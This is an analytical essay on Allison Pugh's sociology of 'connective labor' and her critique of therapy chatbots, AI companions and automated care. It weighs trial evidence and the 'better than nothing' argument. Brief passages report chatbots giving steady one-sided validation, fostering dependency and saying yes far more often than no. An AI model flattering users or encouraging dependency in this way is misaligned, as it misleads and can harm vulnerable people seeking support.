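# Allison Pugh's critique of AI therapy bots, companions and machine empathy

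## Connective labor and the research behind the critique, 2012 to 2018

Allison Pugh, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University, studies work that depends on one person understanding another. She criticizes chatbots that companies offer as therapists, tutors, companions or sympathetic listeners. She argues that these programs can make people feel seen, but that being seen by another human does something more, which a society will lose if it hands this work to machines. She makes the argument most fully in *The Last Human Job* (Princeton University Press, 2024). The book won the American Sociological Association's Best Book Award, according to *Allison Pugh*, a profile by the Council of Independent Colleges.

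The first edition had the subtitle *The Work of Connecting in a Disconnected World*. The paperback, published on 27 January 2026, changed it to *Seeing Each Other in an Age of Automation*. Evans (2026), in a review of the new edition titled *The Last Human Job*, reports that Pugh writes in her introduction that the big technology companies have "doubled down on the automation" of this kind of work since 2024. The interviews behind both editions predate ChatGPT, which affects how far they can support the argument.

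### What connective labor is

Pugh's central term is connective labor, work that "involves 'seeing' the other and reflecting that understanding back," as Jacobin's *Capital Is Degrading Connective Labor* (2025) quotes from her book. In UVA Today's *Q&A*, Pugh points out that people generally pay for a result, such as a student learning algebra or a patient managing diabetes, rather than for the connective labor that produces it. Teachers, therapists and primary care doctors do a great deal of this work, and Pugh says that hairdressers, managers, lawyers and sales staff do too.

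*The Unique Magic That Happens When Two People Come Together*, Fetterolf's interview with Pugh, breaks connective labor into three components. The worker listens with empathy, manages her own emotions, and "witnesses", or reflects back what she has seen. The second component comes from Arlie Hochschild, Pugh's doctoral adviser, who studied how people manage feelings as part of paid work. Pugh wanted a separate term because existing ones ("soft skills", "emotional intelligence") missed the give and take. In *The Humanity of Connective Labor*, a Human Centered podcast conversation, she explains that both people do this work together, so the person on the receiving end has to be able to say when the worker's reflection isn't quite right and correct it.

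The book opens with Erin Nash, an apprentice hospital chaplain, and a patient who has a breathing tube he does not want. He is furious and cannot say so. Nash sees this, hands him a box of tissues and asks why he doesn't throw it against the wall. He grabs her arm, pulls her in and holds on for fifteen minutes. When they meet again, the tube is out, and he tells her there is nothing like being seen by a stranger in the worst moment of your life.

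The listening in this story involves almost no words. The tissue box is the reflection, showing the man what Nash thinks he feels. His grip is the reply, though someone who felt patronized might have pushed the box off the bed. Pugh calls seeing someone wrongly "misrecognition" and treats it as a constant risk of the work. One therapist told her about misreading a patient, a military veteran, who said at the end of the session that she would be too busy to come for a while. The therapist phoned midweek, said she thought she had got something wrong, and asked the veteran to correct her. The veteran came back, made a lot of progress, and later said the therapist's admission was what had helped.

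Pugh concludes from stories like these that connective labor gives both worker and client purpose, dignity and a better understanding of themselves. That may well be true of the encounters she describes. But in *The Irreducible Link*, a review of the book, Thomé objects that Pugh sees connective labor in an extremely positive light and mentions only in passing that it can serve other ends, as in politics or sales. The objection seems right, because a good salesman also reads his customer closely and reflects back what he reads, and the customer may feel seen while buying something he does not need. Feeling seen is therefore weak evidence of having received good care, whether from a person or from anything else.

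### From a quarrel about interviews to Silicon Valley

The idea grew out of a dispute over research methods. In 2010 the American sociologist John Levi Martin argued that long interviews are not a good enough way to study culture, which, according to Gibson-Light, started a debate about whether the method was legitimate. As Pugh roughly remembers it, the critics argued that a long interview gives people time to rework their reasons until they look good, so a survey that catches fast reactions gets closer to what they really think.

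Pugh wrote her reply in 2012, and it appeared in a journal the following February. In *What good are interviews for thinking about culture?* (Pugh, 2013), she argued that researchers should expect people to contradict themselves and should use the contradictions as data. She named four kinds of information in interviews: the honorable (how people would like to come across), the schematic (the images and metaphors they think with), the visceral (what they feel in the gut) and "meta-feelings" (how they feel about their own feelings).

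Pugh kept thinking about a remark her interviewees often made at the end of a session, that it had been just like therapy. She had spent between one and four hours drawing out a stranger's account and reflecting it back so that the stranger could correct her, which is very nearly what the chaplain did. Although she thought the survey researchers were wrong about interviews, she decided they had raised a good question about how anyone could make such personal and idiosyncratic work available to large numbers of people.

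Pugh began the project in 2015. Her curriculum vitae lists a fellowship in 2016–17 at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences at Stanford, and she credits that year with half the book's argument. She says that anywhere else she would have written about what connective labor is and missed the part about AI. Stanford faculty introduced her to engineers building what she calls socio-emotional AI, meaning AI that responds to people's feelings or takes part in relationships. She started interviewing them too, asking why they did this work and how they sold it to funders and the public. Most did not strike her as villains, and many believed they were bringing help to people who would otherwise get none.

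In 2018 the National Science Foundation gave Pugh $205,000 for a project titled "The Last Human Job?: Systematizing Connective Labor". She later used "The Last Human Job", without the question mark, as the title of her book.

### What a hundred interviews can show

Pugh's 2022 article from the same project, *Emotions and the Systematization of Connective Labor*, reports 106 in-depth interviews and more than 300 hours of observation. The study centered on therapists, doctors and teachers, but Pugh also interviewed nurses, chaplains, home health aides, hairdressers and managers, some of the people these workers serve, and the administrators and engineers who were trying to make the work more systematic. She observed in clinics, schools, therapy sessions and a robotics laboratory. She had not originally planned to include doctors, but says they sought her out because electronic record-keeping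 was ruining the part of their job she was studying.

A sample like this is good for finding a pattern that nobody has named. Pugh kept noticing that the funeral director, the home health aide, the doctor, the teacher and the therapist sounded alike. Their jobs differ so much in pay and training that the resemblance is decent evidence of a shared component. The interviews also show in detail how practitioners think they do this shared work, including how they recover from mistakes.

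Pugh's interviews cannot show how common the reported experiences are. Most of the testimony comes from practitioners, who may overestimate how well their clients felt understood, and the doctors who come forward to complain about record-keeping are not a random sample. Pugh did not assign people to a human or a machine, so the study cannot show which people do better with each. Using long, attentive interviews to find out whether people value attention is also slightly circular, since those who agree to open up to a stranger for two hours probably value it more than most.

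Pugh's argument is about the United States and, more loosely, the West, where she thinks the yearning to be seen has become intense. She does not think this yearning is universal, and she mentions anthropological work on cultures in which people would rather not be easily read.

### How the work becomes automatable

In Pugh's account, employers change a therapist's work a little at a time and introduce the machine only at the end.

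The problem begins when each worker has too many people to serve. "The biggest impediment to warm, empathetic, connective labor is sheer overload," according to a line from the book quoted in AAMCNews' *Human connection in health care is under threat*. One doctor at a community clinic described his day to Pugh as a hamster wheel that turned every fifteen minutes.

Next, the employer asks the same worker to produce data about each encounter. Pugh's main example is the electronic health record. Doctors spend nearly two hours on these records for every hour with patients, according to research that the California Health Care Foundation relays from the physician Abraham Verghese. Several doctors in Pugh's study were proud that they had learned to look a patient in the eye while typing, which she counts as a symptom of the demand for data.

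Scripts accompany the collection of data. They save tired workers some effort, and Pugh grants that it was to some degree good that the teachers and doctors she observed used such systems to cope. She also says that cognitive behavioral therapy, in which the therapist follows set sequences of exercises, has made people she knows much better. But she worries about where the steps lead. A young psychology graduate whom she calls Veronica Agostini worked as a "coach" for a start-up that treated social anxiety online. The firm had more or less put a therapy workbook on a website, and it gave the coaches text templates to send. The clients wanted to talk to someone who listened without judging, and some talked to Agostini every week for months. She quit after the firm raised her load from seven clients a day to twelve. Officially, she had never done therapy, so on paper there was little for a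 machine to replace.

By this stage, the standard of comparison has dropped. A program does not look so bad next to a doctor who reads questions off a screen, and people start to think that "AI can do better than that." Automation then feels, in Pugh's words, like "either a relief or not that big a deal."

Pugh calls the grocery checkout her "cautionary parable". A hundred years ago, she says, grocery clerks talked to their customers and knew who they were shopping for. Pressure to be efficient then reduced the job to moving as many goods as possible past a till, so by the time self-checkout machines arrived, clerks and customers had no relationship left to lose. Pugh argues that each new script moves professionals further along the same path, even though they think their own work is nothing like a cashier's.

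How good is this argument? The checkout has the order of events that Pugh needs, but order is not cause. Scanning a barcode is easy to mechanize and wages cost money, so a chatty cashier might have lost the job just the same. Health records are an unfinished case, since they have been eating into doctors' attention for years and the doctors are still there. Software can sometimes push the other way as well. When her AAMCNews interviewer remarked that his doctor typed less and looked at him more now that an AI tool took the notes, Pugh called it "a positive". (She also knew of a diabetes doctor whose AI note-taker ignored the first twenty minutes or so of a visit, in which he had asked whether the patient still lived with a sister and got a lift to the grocery store.)

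The account explains why people accept a substitute better than it explains how engineers build one. Large language models learn from vast amounts of ordinary text, so they do not need a job to be scripted before they can do it. It was natural to suppose that machines did in 2016, when therapy software ran largely on scripts that somebody had to write. A chatbot can now imitate a good, unhurried listener as readily as a harried one, so protecting human care from degradation, though worthwhile, would not by itself prevent its automation.

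### The automation frontier

Pugh uses the term "automation frontier" for the shifting line between what people give to machines and what they keep for themselves. In Thomé's summary, the line first separated manual from intellectual tasks, then routine tasks from the rest. More recently people have drawn it around emotion, on the theory that machines cannot reproduce empathy, cooperation or leadership, but socio-emotional AI has already crossed that line.

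Pugh rejects the common claim that machines will never be creative. If creativity means combining knowledge and practices from different places into something new, she says, ChatGPT already does it and will get better. But she told Human Centered that when one human being sees another, "by definition, that cannot be mechanized."

If the seer must be human by definition, no machine qualifies, but the definition doesn't show that anything of value depends on the difference. Earlier lines between human and machine work also seemed natural to the people who drew them, which is a reason to be cautious about this one. The other half of Pugh's idea, that this line is negotiated, is stronger. People argue about how much automation they will accept, and they can refuse to hand over a task that a machine does perfectly well.

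### The virtual discharge nurse

In 2018 Pugh wrote in *The New Yorker* about Timothy Bickmore, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who developed AI programs for patients with low incomes, including a palliative care consultant and a virtual nurse. In the case she described, patients seemed glad to hand a task over to AI. The California Health Care Foundation called the essay "equal parts awe-inspiring and alarming" and summarized it alongside Bickmore's own study.

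The virtual nurse explained to hospital patients how to look after themselves at home. *Using technology to engage hospitalised patients in their care*, a review of research on such tools, describes a pilot whose details match Bickmore's. Staff wheeled a touchscreen kiosk to the patient, and an animated character went through medications, follow-up appointments, diet, exercise and test results, with an accompanying printed booklet. Patients could ask for more detail, and 60% did.

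Bickmore tested the program with 19 patients at Boston Medical Center, and 14 of them (74%) said they would rather get their discharge information from the virtual nurse than from a doctor or nurse. The program especially helped the eight patients with low health literacy, meaning they had trouble with the reading and arithmetic that patients need. Bickmore estimates that these patients need about an hour with someone to understand complicated discharge instructions, but hospital staff spend an average of seven minutes.

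Bebinger (2011), in *Meet Louise, Your (Electronic) Discharge Nurse*, had already reported a similar result for the Boston radio station WBUR. Most patients at the same hospital preferred an automated nurse named Louise. Brian Jack, a doctor who helped design her, attributed this to patience and added, "She has empathy." Virtual nurses may also affect health care itself. Big Think's *Virtual Nurses Better than Real Doctors* reports, second-hand and without figures, that researchers found people who had used a virtual nurse called Elizabeth were more likely, a month after discharge, to know their diagnosis and to have made a follow-up appointment.

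Pugh's essay, as the foundation summarizes it, concluded that the indifferent care of AI can benefit patients in some situations. Jack's "empathy" and this "indifferent care" describe much the same experience, though the terms sound like opposites. Louise did not hurry anyone, and patients found it easier to admit to her that they smoked or had not understood. This was a considerable concession from someone who would become a leading critic of such programs, and the evidence supports her limited conclusion. Discharge instructions are mostly information, and a machine can do a good job of going through them slowly, twice if need be.

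The seven minutes also fit Pugh's account of degraded work rather closely. The hospital had already cut the nurse's time for the task to about a ninth of what the neediest patients required, so patients were comparing a hurried nurse with a program that had no time limit. Bickmore's study did not include a nurse with an hour to spare, so it doesn't show whether patients would have preferred the program to such a nurse.

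## The 2024 book's answer to "better than nothing"

Bickmore built his virtual nurse for patients who would otherwise get little of anyone's time. As Pugh recalls his reasoning, people with low incomes rarely get to see a palliative care consultant, so they might as well have an artificial one. Many engineers gave her versions of this argument, which she calls "better than nothing". She also heard that AI and people are "better together", because the machine can take over part of a job and leave the worker free for the rest, and that AI is "better than humans", mainly because people feel less ashamed in front of a machine. She told Human Centered that engineers seem to be throwing everything at the wall to see what sticks.

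Pugh finds "better than humans" the most powerful of these arguments. But "better than nothing" may matter more for policy, because it can justify a program far worse than a therapist if the person using it has no therapist.

### The case for the bot

For many Americans, "nothing" fairly describes the mental health care they get. About 137 million Americans, or two in five, live in areas that the federal government classes as short of mental health professionals, according to Psychiatric Times' *AI Chatbots and the Erosion of Therapeutic Discomfort* (2026). In Dartmouth College's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist at the college, says there are 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an average wait of 48 days for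 behavioral health services and a 2022 survey in which 60% of therapists were taking no new patients.

WBHM's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* reports that Kristen Johansson saw the same therapist for five years, through her mother's death and a divorce. Then the therapist stopped taking insurance, and the price of a session rose from $30 to $275. Johansson could not afford even the reduced rate she was offered, and the referrals did not lead to a new therapist. Six months later she was talking to ChatGPT every day, for $20 a month. She said that it never rushed her, and that when she woke from a bad dream, it gave her comfort she could not get from a human.

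Vecchione and colleagues heard similar stories from 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's discounted rate. Another wanted a person to talk to and would not wish a bot on anybody, but had nobody else.

Defenders of the bot need to claim only that Johansson is better off with one than without one, and that taking it away would not bring her counselor back. They don't have to claim that it is as good as a therapist. Jacobson, whose laboratory is testing a bot, says there is "no replacement for in-person care." Pugh accepts that many engineers who argue this way are sincere, but she objects to what the argument leaves out.

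### A technical fix for a political problem

Pugh starts by asking why these people have nothing. She told Human Centered that engineers are "using technology to solve a problem that we have created politically". If political choices produced the shortage, different choices could reduce it. She names better staffing ratios and full funding for public clinics and classrooms. In a 2024 essay for Time, she also proposed limits on working hours and on how many clients or students each worker takes on. These limits would worsen the shortage at first, since each therapist would see fewer people, and would help only if somebody also paid for more therapists.

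The same essay compares technologists to the guests in an old joke who complain that the food at a Catskills resort is terrible and the portions are too small. Technologists complain that human care is often judgmental and that there is too little of it. Pugh thinks working conditions explain much of both problems. A pediatrician she calls Jenna told her, "I don't invite people to open up because I don't have time." Jenna types with one hand on the doorknob while other patients wait. With more colleagues, she could see fewer patients and listen to them better.

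A bot does not change Jenna's schedule. The clinic still has too few doctors, and its managers now have a cheaper way to live with that. The bot can also use up money that could otherwise go to staff. According to Thomé's summary of the book, large technology budgets end up being spent mostly on tools that make up for missing human work. Valerie Black, who wrote her Berkeley doctoral dissertation on a Silicon Valley start-up that makes therapy bots, describes a world where people treat a shortage of care as a given. In such a world, artificial caregivers come to seem necessary. Pugh wants people to stop treating the shortage as a given.

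Johansson's story supports Pugh more than it first appears to. The counselor was still working and willing to see her. Johansson couldn't afford the $245 a session, but an insurer or a government could have paid it. Calling ChatGPT better than nothing in her case overlooks that obvious alternative.

For many other people, though, there are not yet enough therapists. A therapist who sees 25 people a week, each for twelve weeks, can treat about a hundred people a year, so Jacobson's 1,600 patients would take her about sixteen years. Many of those patients don't want therapy or need less than twelve weeks of it, but it is hard to see how any budget could close a gap that large quickly.

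Human care is also expensive because it takes so many hours. Virginia Postrel made this point about home care workers on her Dynamist Blog around the start of the pandemic. A year has 8,760 hours, so round-the-clock care at $11 an hour costs $96,360 before room and board. She argued that caregivers earn little because the work is "so labor-intensive that at higher wages, hardly anyone could afford it." An hour of therapy a week costs much less, and voters can decide to pay even for round-the-clock care. Postrel's arithmetic therefore doesn't refute Pugh, but it does show that "simply improving staffing ratios", as Pugh puts it, would be slow and expensive.

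### Three futures

In Eisenberg's *Allison Pugh on the Bonds That Sustain Us*, an interview for the Stanford Center on Longevity, Pugh describes three futures for this kind of work and says none of them is good.

She calls one the triage model, in which machines handle the easy cases and pass the complicated ones to a person. Airline customers already deal with this, she says, and may reach an agent only by screaming "Agent! Agent!" into the phone. A clinic could do better by letting a program answer routine questions and promptly sending everyone else to a nurse. But the airline version is maddening because the company saves money whenever a caller gives up, and a clinic under the same pressure might well copy it.

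In the inequality model, people with low incomes get a bot and wealthy people get a person. Pugh finds this one "really insidious". In a December 2024 *New York Times* column about the book, Jessica Grose quoted Pugh's view that having a human attend to your needs "has become a luxury good." The Oman Observer reprinted the column as *Human interaction is now a luxury good*. Grose wrote that the very rich get concierge medicine and private schools with tiny classes and "dead tree books", while everyone else waits a long time for fifteen minutes with a harried doctor.

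Grose also gave her own answer to "better than nothing", an argument she often hears when she reports on education and therapy. In the column, as excerpted in IPK's *Human Interaction Is Now a Luxury Good*, she objects that too many people accept the argument without considering its social harm, or the technology's financial cost and environmental damage. "A.I. chatbots don't come for free," she writes. Pugh's objection would still apply even if the chatbots were free and did no environmental damage, because she is asking why the poor have no one to see them in the first place.

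Johansson's two prices, $20 a month for the bot and $275 an hour for the counselor, fit the inequality model well. But she had lost the counselor before she opened the app, so the prices don't show that the bot made her worse off. The bot deepens inequality if an insurer, a school district or a state uses it to justify paying for fewer human counselors. Pugh thinks this will happen, and she gives an example of how it might begin.

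### Tutors, advisers and the webinar

The example comes from what Pugh calls the binary model, in which machines do the thinking and humans do the feeling. She told Eisenberg about a Silicon Valley school where most of the adults were either "content specialists" or "advisers". The specialists taught small groups brief lessons on a particular concept. The advisers sat with their computers open and met each child alone once a week. Pugh predicts that a school with less money would drop the specialists and keep "just professional feelers."

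The arrangement she saw gives children a weekly conversation alone with an adult, which many in ordinary schools never get. Pugh calls the model perhaps the most palatable of her three futures, but she thinks it wrongly separates thinking from feeling, since most work takes both at once. A teacher explaining fractions, for example, has to notice the child who is only pretending to follow and guess what that child has misunderstood. An adviser who hears about the problem on Friday may not know enough about fractions to help.

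Women have traditionally done more of the listening and feeling, and Pugh also links the income gap between men and women partly to how much of their work involves dealing with people. She says she does not know whether that work would gain in value or push more wages down if it became the human share of every job.

A harder case is a child who learns mathematics from a webinar, with no adviser. Pugh raises the objection herself: "If it works, it works. Who needs a teacher?" Her first answer is that teaching matters to teachers. That is a good reason to treat teachers well, but it will not persuade a parent whose child's school cannot find one. Her second answer is that something happens between teacher and child that matters to both of them and to the wider community. She grants that if education were only a download of information, students could stay at home.

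In the *Time* essay, a private school principal she calls Bert makes a stronger claim. He thinks children do not really take in the material until they feel seen by their teacher. If Bert is right, the webinar is worse even at teaching mathematics. Researchers could test this by comparing what similar children learn with and without a teacher who knows them. Pugh offers the testimony of teachers, who are well placed to notice such an effect but also have a motive to believe in it. Without a test, her reply shows that a child taught by webinar may miss something, but not that the child will fail to learn algebra.

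### The promise of free time

Proponents of the "better together" argument often promise that AI will do the drudgery and free people for more meaningful work. Pugh thinks this is naive about employers. She told Human Centered that they do not sit around wondering how to make your job more meaningful, and that "if your job can be done by machine, they let you go."

Hospitals cannot easily let their doctors go, so Pugh expects them to use any time AI saves to increase patient loads. She made this prediction at a meeting of medical educators in November 2025, according to AAMC's *Doctors, beware*. Around the same time, she said in Beauty at Work's *Can AI Replace Human Connection?* that doctors were thanking God for AI note-takers that spared them two hours of data entry, while chiefs of medicine had told her of plans to "give them more people to see."

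She does not say how many chiefs of medicine she spoke to, and their plans may not be carried out. But her prediction is probably right, because American clinics are mostly paid by the service, so a free fifteen minutes earns a clinic money only if it sees another patient in that time.

It is also hard to reconcile with her complaint about the shortage. If a doctor who used to see 20 patients a day now sees 23, three more people get care from a human that day. For people on a waiting list, that is better than nothing in a sense Pugh ought to welcome. The other 20 lose the longer conversations they might have had. Clinics will have to divide the saved time between longer conversations and more patients, and Pugh's argument is a reason to reserve some of it for conversation, but not all of it.

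### What the trials compare

In trials, bots have on the whole proved better than nothing, at least for a few weeks. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term drops in symptoms of depression and mixed results for anxiety. In the earliest randomized trial, college students who used a bot called Woebot for two weeks improved more on depression than students who received only information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations, which researchers usually call moderate.

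The best-known trial tested Therabot, a generative AI chatbot from Jacobson's group at Dartmouth. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned them to Therabot or a waitlist control group, which received no treatment until the trial ended.

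Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that over four weeks of treatment, symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating fell more among Therabot users than among people on the waitlist, and that the users were still doing better at eight weeks. Jacobson told Dartmouth News that the improvements were comparable to those reported for ordinary outpatient therapy. Nobody in the trial saw a therapist instead, so he was comparing his participants with patients in other studies.

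More than 70 specialists spent over 100,000 hours refining Therabot, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Nutrition*. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that a person monitored every exchange during the trial and stepped in if a reply was harmful or departed from the evidence. Therabot is a good example of Pugh's complaint that AI hides the human labor it depends on. Nobody monitors Johansson's exchanges, so the trial's result does not carry over directly to her.

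One trial gets closer to what Johansson does. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) divided 147 English-speaking adults among a purpose-built therapy app, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention. They asked each person in the first two groups to have nine sessions over three weeks. Compared with no intervention, the therapy app improved scores on one standard depression questionnaire by 0.47 standard deviations, and ChatGPT improved them by 0.44. Neither made a clear difference to anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression, and the therapy app did not clearly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

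The trial was small, and the researchers had planned it to detect only very large effects, so it may have missed smaller differences between the two bots. It also excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. Only 39% of the therapy app group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Engineers had described this problem to Pugh, saying that people download such apps, use them for a week and never open them again. Their remedy was to add human beings to the app.

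These results support "better than nothing" as a statement about symptoms over several weeks, but they cannot show that the alternative had to be nothing. A waitlist trial holds the shortage of care fixed and tests whether a bot helps people affected by it. Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned people to a waitlist, which is a sensible way to find out whether a treatment works. Outside the trial, people wait because of decisions about insurance, training and pay, and symptom scores cannot show whether those decisions were necessary.

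A fairer test of Pugh's reply would give one group of patients a bot and spend the same money on human help for another. That might not buy many hours with a therapist, but it could buy some time with a trained coach or a support group. Kuta and colleagues compared two machines, which is a better test than using a waitlist but doesn't show how a bot compares with human help. The review *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* calls for larger trials, ideally with active comparison groups. If human help worked better for the same money, "better than nothing" would be a poor reason to buy the bot. Pugh would have to base her case on benefits that symptom scores don't measure if the bot worked better.

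The "better than nothing" argument can also fail if the bot does harm. The people Vecchione and colleagues followed valued the bots' patience and low cost, but they also described dependency and steady, one-sided validation. The researchers call this a "structurally unfair tradeoff" because people accept the risks for lack of other support, and the products' design encourages them to keep talking.

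### The person who cannot wait

Even if Pugh is right about the causes, legislatures take years to fund clinics, and a better staffing ratio later won't help someone who is desperate tonight.

Louis Kim, a former Hewlett-Packard vice president now studying for the ministry with a focus on hospice and palliative care, put this to her on Beauty at Work. He described a debate at a forum on AI and theology in Rome about a hypothetical poor country that could afford a hundred hospitals with no human staff, but only twenty if an ethicist insisted on a person or two in each. Several ethicists there replied that having to make such a choice reflects a breakdown in society, which Kim recognized as the argument of Pugh's book. But he said this does not help someone whose grandmother lives in a home across the country, has almost no visitors, and "would appreciate a little robot to chat with."

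Pugh said she agreed with both sides. She worried that solving the individual's problem makes the situation behind it permanent. If AI is used wherever it is "better than nothing," she said, "you're baking the existing inequalities" into the system. Kim called this a slippery slope argument, though he granted the danger was real. Pugh then narrowed her claim, saying the danger is smaller "when individuals do it than when policymakers do it."

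This is a real concession, and the argument is better for it.

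## What being seen by a machine lacks, as argued in 2024 and 2025

Pugh would object to therapy bots even if every American could afford a therapist. Her deeper complaint is about what happens between a person and a machine, though she concedes that people can feel seen by one. Michael Barbaro, host of the *New York Times* podcast The Daily, once asked ChatGPT about being too critical (Pugh later remembered the subject as perfectionism). It answered much as a therapist might, and Pugh's Time essay quotes him as saying, "Ooh, I'm feeling seen—really seen!"

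Pugh accepts his account, and told Human Centered that people can certainly feel seen by a machine. But she asks whether that feeling brings the dignity, purpose, understanding and ties to a wider community that she thinks people get from being seen by a person. According to Evans, Pugh notes in her introduction to the 2026 edition of *The Last Human Job* that millions of people now have AI companions, and that companies offer chatbots for medical opinions, coaching and counseling. She then asks whether people need to be seen by another human being.

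### Dignity, purpose and understanding

Pugh uses "dignity" to mean something like the sense that you count. The hospital patient with the unwanted breathing tube had lost it because nobody was paying attention to what he wanted. *Cogeneration in the Age of AI*, CoGenerate's 2026 conversation with Pugh, includes a more everyday case from her book. Betty Sinclair, a home health aide from Guyana, went to work for a couple in New York. The wife, Willa, was so rude that aides were quitting almost daily. Sinclair worked out that Willa was hurt because the aides looked after her husband and ignored her. Sinclair began cooking for both of them, against agency policy, and Willa opened up.

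Purpose is close to motivation, though Pugh finds "motivation" too small a word for what people do for each other. On understanding, teachers told her that children need an adult to reflect them back so they can figure out who they are and how they learn. Pamela, a Bay Area teacher, had selective mutism as a girl. One middle school teacher took the time to find out that it was a response to her family's constant moves, and Pamela decided to become that kind of teacher.

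These effects probably don't all depend on a human being to the same degree. Understanding looks the easiest for a machine to provide. If a program had connected Pamela's silence with the moves, the insight would have been just as true. Whether a machine can provide purpose varies by person, since some people will walk an extra mile to reach the goal on a step counter. Dignity is the hardest, because Willa's breakfast mattered to her only as Sinclair's choice not to ignore her as the other aides had. A kitchen robot that cooked for everyone in the house would have fed Willa too, but the meal wouldn't have shown that anyone thought she was worth the effort.

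The worker benefits too. In a review for La Vie des idées (2025), Thomé stresses that for Pugh this work has value in itself, apart from the teaching or treatment it makes possible. Sinclair took pride in her work despite the low wages. Evans mentions Martha, a postal worker in Texas, whose customers gave her a going-away party and their phone numbers, which made her cry. Replacing workers with bots would remove these rewards, but it would also remove the distress of doing the work badly. Pugh found that practitioners are haunted by the people they have misread, so it would be odd to count only the lost rewards.

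### The depersonalization crisis

Pugh thinks the public debate has misnamed the problem AI companions are supposed to solve. In a 2025 Aeon essay, which the blogger ava, in *[quote] the unseen by allison pugh* quotes at length, she argues that much of what pundits call loneliness is really "depersonalisation", in which people feel "profoundly invisible". Someone can have a loving family and still feel this way at work, at the clinic and in every shop.

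She traces the feeling to several causes. Armies and other mass institutions treat everyone alike, and so do scripted exchanges with chatbots. Some people live in a community without belonging to it, perhaps because they have just moved there or their neighbors look down on them. Others spend hours scrolling through other people's lives while nobody looks at theirs. Pugh thinks all of this affects the least advantaged people most.

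The diagnosis affects which remedies look sensible. If people are lonely, any connection might help, even one with a machine, but if they feel invisible to other people, "the mechanised relationship becomes a harder sell." Pugh calls technologists "merchants of loneliness" and compares them to deodorant makers, who publicize an embarrassing problem and then sell the cure.

The distinction between loneliness and invisibility is useful, but it settles part of the argument in advance. If the problem is being invisible to people, a machine cannot solve it, however much better the user feels. Pugh also connects feeling unseen with the anger of white working-class men, some of the force behind Black Lives Matter, and deaths from suicide and overdose. It may well contribute to all of these, but people who lose their jobs or fear the police have reasons to be angry even if everyone around them sees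 them, and interviews with therapists and teachers cannot separate these causes.

Her best evidence is on a smaller scale. In the *Time* essay, she cites *Is Efficiency Overrated?*, a 2013 study which found that people who talked to their barista gained more well-being from the visit than people who hurried through it. A customer who orders from a screen loses that benefit. The study doesn't show that such small losses harm the health of a democracy, though they could add up.

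### The boy and the soda

Engineers also told Pugh that AI can be better than humans, and she thinks their strongest argument is about shame. One doctor she interviewed had worked for years to win the trust of a boy from a low-income family and his mother. When the mother then asked for help with his obesity, the doctor told him he needed to stop having so many sodas. He started crying in her office, and she never saw him again.

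The advice was probably sound, but Pugh thinks the boy heard a person he trusted blame him for something he was already ashamed of. People have less reason to feel shamed by a computer. Pugh says a robust body of research shows that children are more likely to tell a computer than a person that they have been bullied. Adults are also more open with a computer about financial irregularities, and blood donors are more honest about their sexual practices. This matters for care because a doctor can't do much about a patient's diet if the patient lies about it.

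People seem to fear judgment in ordinary situations too. In October 2026, on Bernstein's podcast episode *AI and Human Connections*, Pugh cited a poll by the software company Workday of 3,500 employees who actively use AI. Of these, 37% preferred to brainstorm with AI rather than a colleague because they feared judgment, and 40% often or always chose AI because it was faster and did not challenge their ideas. Active users presumably like AI more than other employees do, so the figures are weak evidence about employees in general. The poll also recorded people's preferences, not whether they tell a machine more of the truth.

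In *All the Lonely People*, Garofalo and Vecchione (2025) asked people who use chatbots for support or company what time of day they turned to them. The usual answer was "When I'm alone." That fits the idea that people confide more easily when nobody is watching, but people also have fewer alternatives when they are alone.

The disclosure findings are a good reason to give people a private way to admit what they are ashamed of, but a weaker reason to have a machine respond, except to people who would never tell a human being, even indirectly. A blood donor who answers honestly on a screen is filling in a questionnaire, which requires no sympathy and which a nurse can read afterward.

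### Whose judgment matters

Pugh replies that computers do judge people. Companies collect data on what people do and say on their machines and use it to make decisions, such as whether to raise an insurance premium. She says this doesn't feel like judgment because no human is looking.

Pugh's reply changes the meaning of "judge". The boy felt ashamed in front of someone, and an insurance premium doesn't cause that kind of shame. Her reply does show that confiding in a computer can be riskier than it feels, which people ought to know. But a law that kept chat records away from insurers would remove much of that risk, and the computer would still be as easy to talk to.

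Her other reply, which she gave to CoGenerate, is that "the fact that people might judge you makes their validation more valuable." One doctor said her patients treated her as if she had "magical listening ears", though she did not think she was especially empathetic. She thought they wanted her to hear their problems because she could judge them but supported them instead.

If that is right, approval from a bot that approves of everything has very little value. Pugh mentioned a study in which, as she recalled, ChatGPT answered yes about ten times as often as no. Engineers could presumably fix that. But few chess players want a program to be proud of them, even though it rejects most moves and they learn something when it rates one highly.

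In the Aeon essay, Pugh describes asking an engineer called Peter what was left for people to contribute. His answer was "an audience that matters", and he was not sure whether anyone could see enough of a human being in a robot that "you want to make it proud of you." I think Peter's version is stronger than Pugh's, because risk alone is not enough. Strangers on the internet judge people all the time, and their approval is not worth much either.

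### Getting it wrong and phoning back

People whose judgment matters can also do more damage when they get it wrong, so Pugh pays a lot of attention to repair. Her main example is the Department of Veterans Affairs therapist who phoned a veteran midweek to ask what she had misunderstood. The patient was used to being a cog in large institutions, and the call convinced her that the therapist actually wanted to see her.

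Therapists call such a break a rupture and have a theory about how to mend it. Pugh says that teachers don't really know the idea and that doctors certainly don't, because they are so afraid of mistakes. She had to assure doctors that she was not asking about medical errors. Adapting the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's phrase about "good enough" mothering, she says that people need only "good enough seeing". A listener can be wrong at first if they are trying and accept correction.

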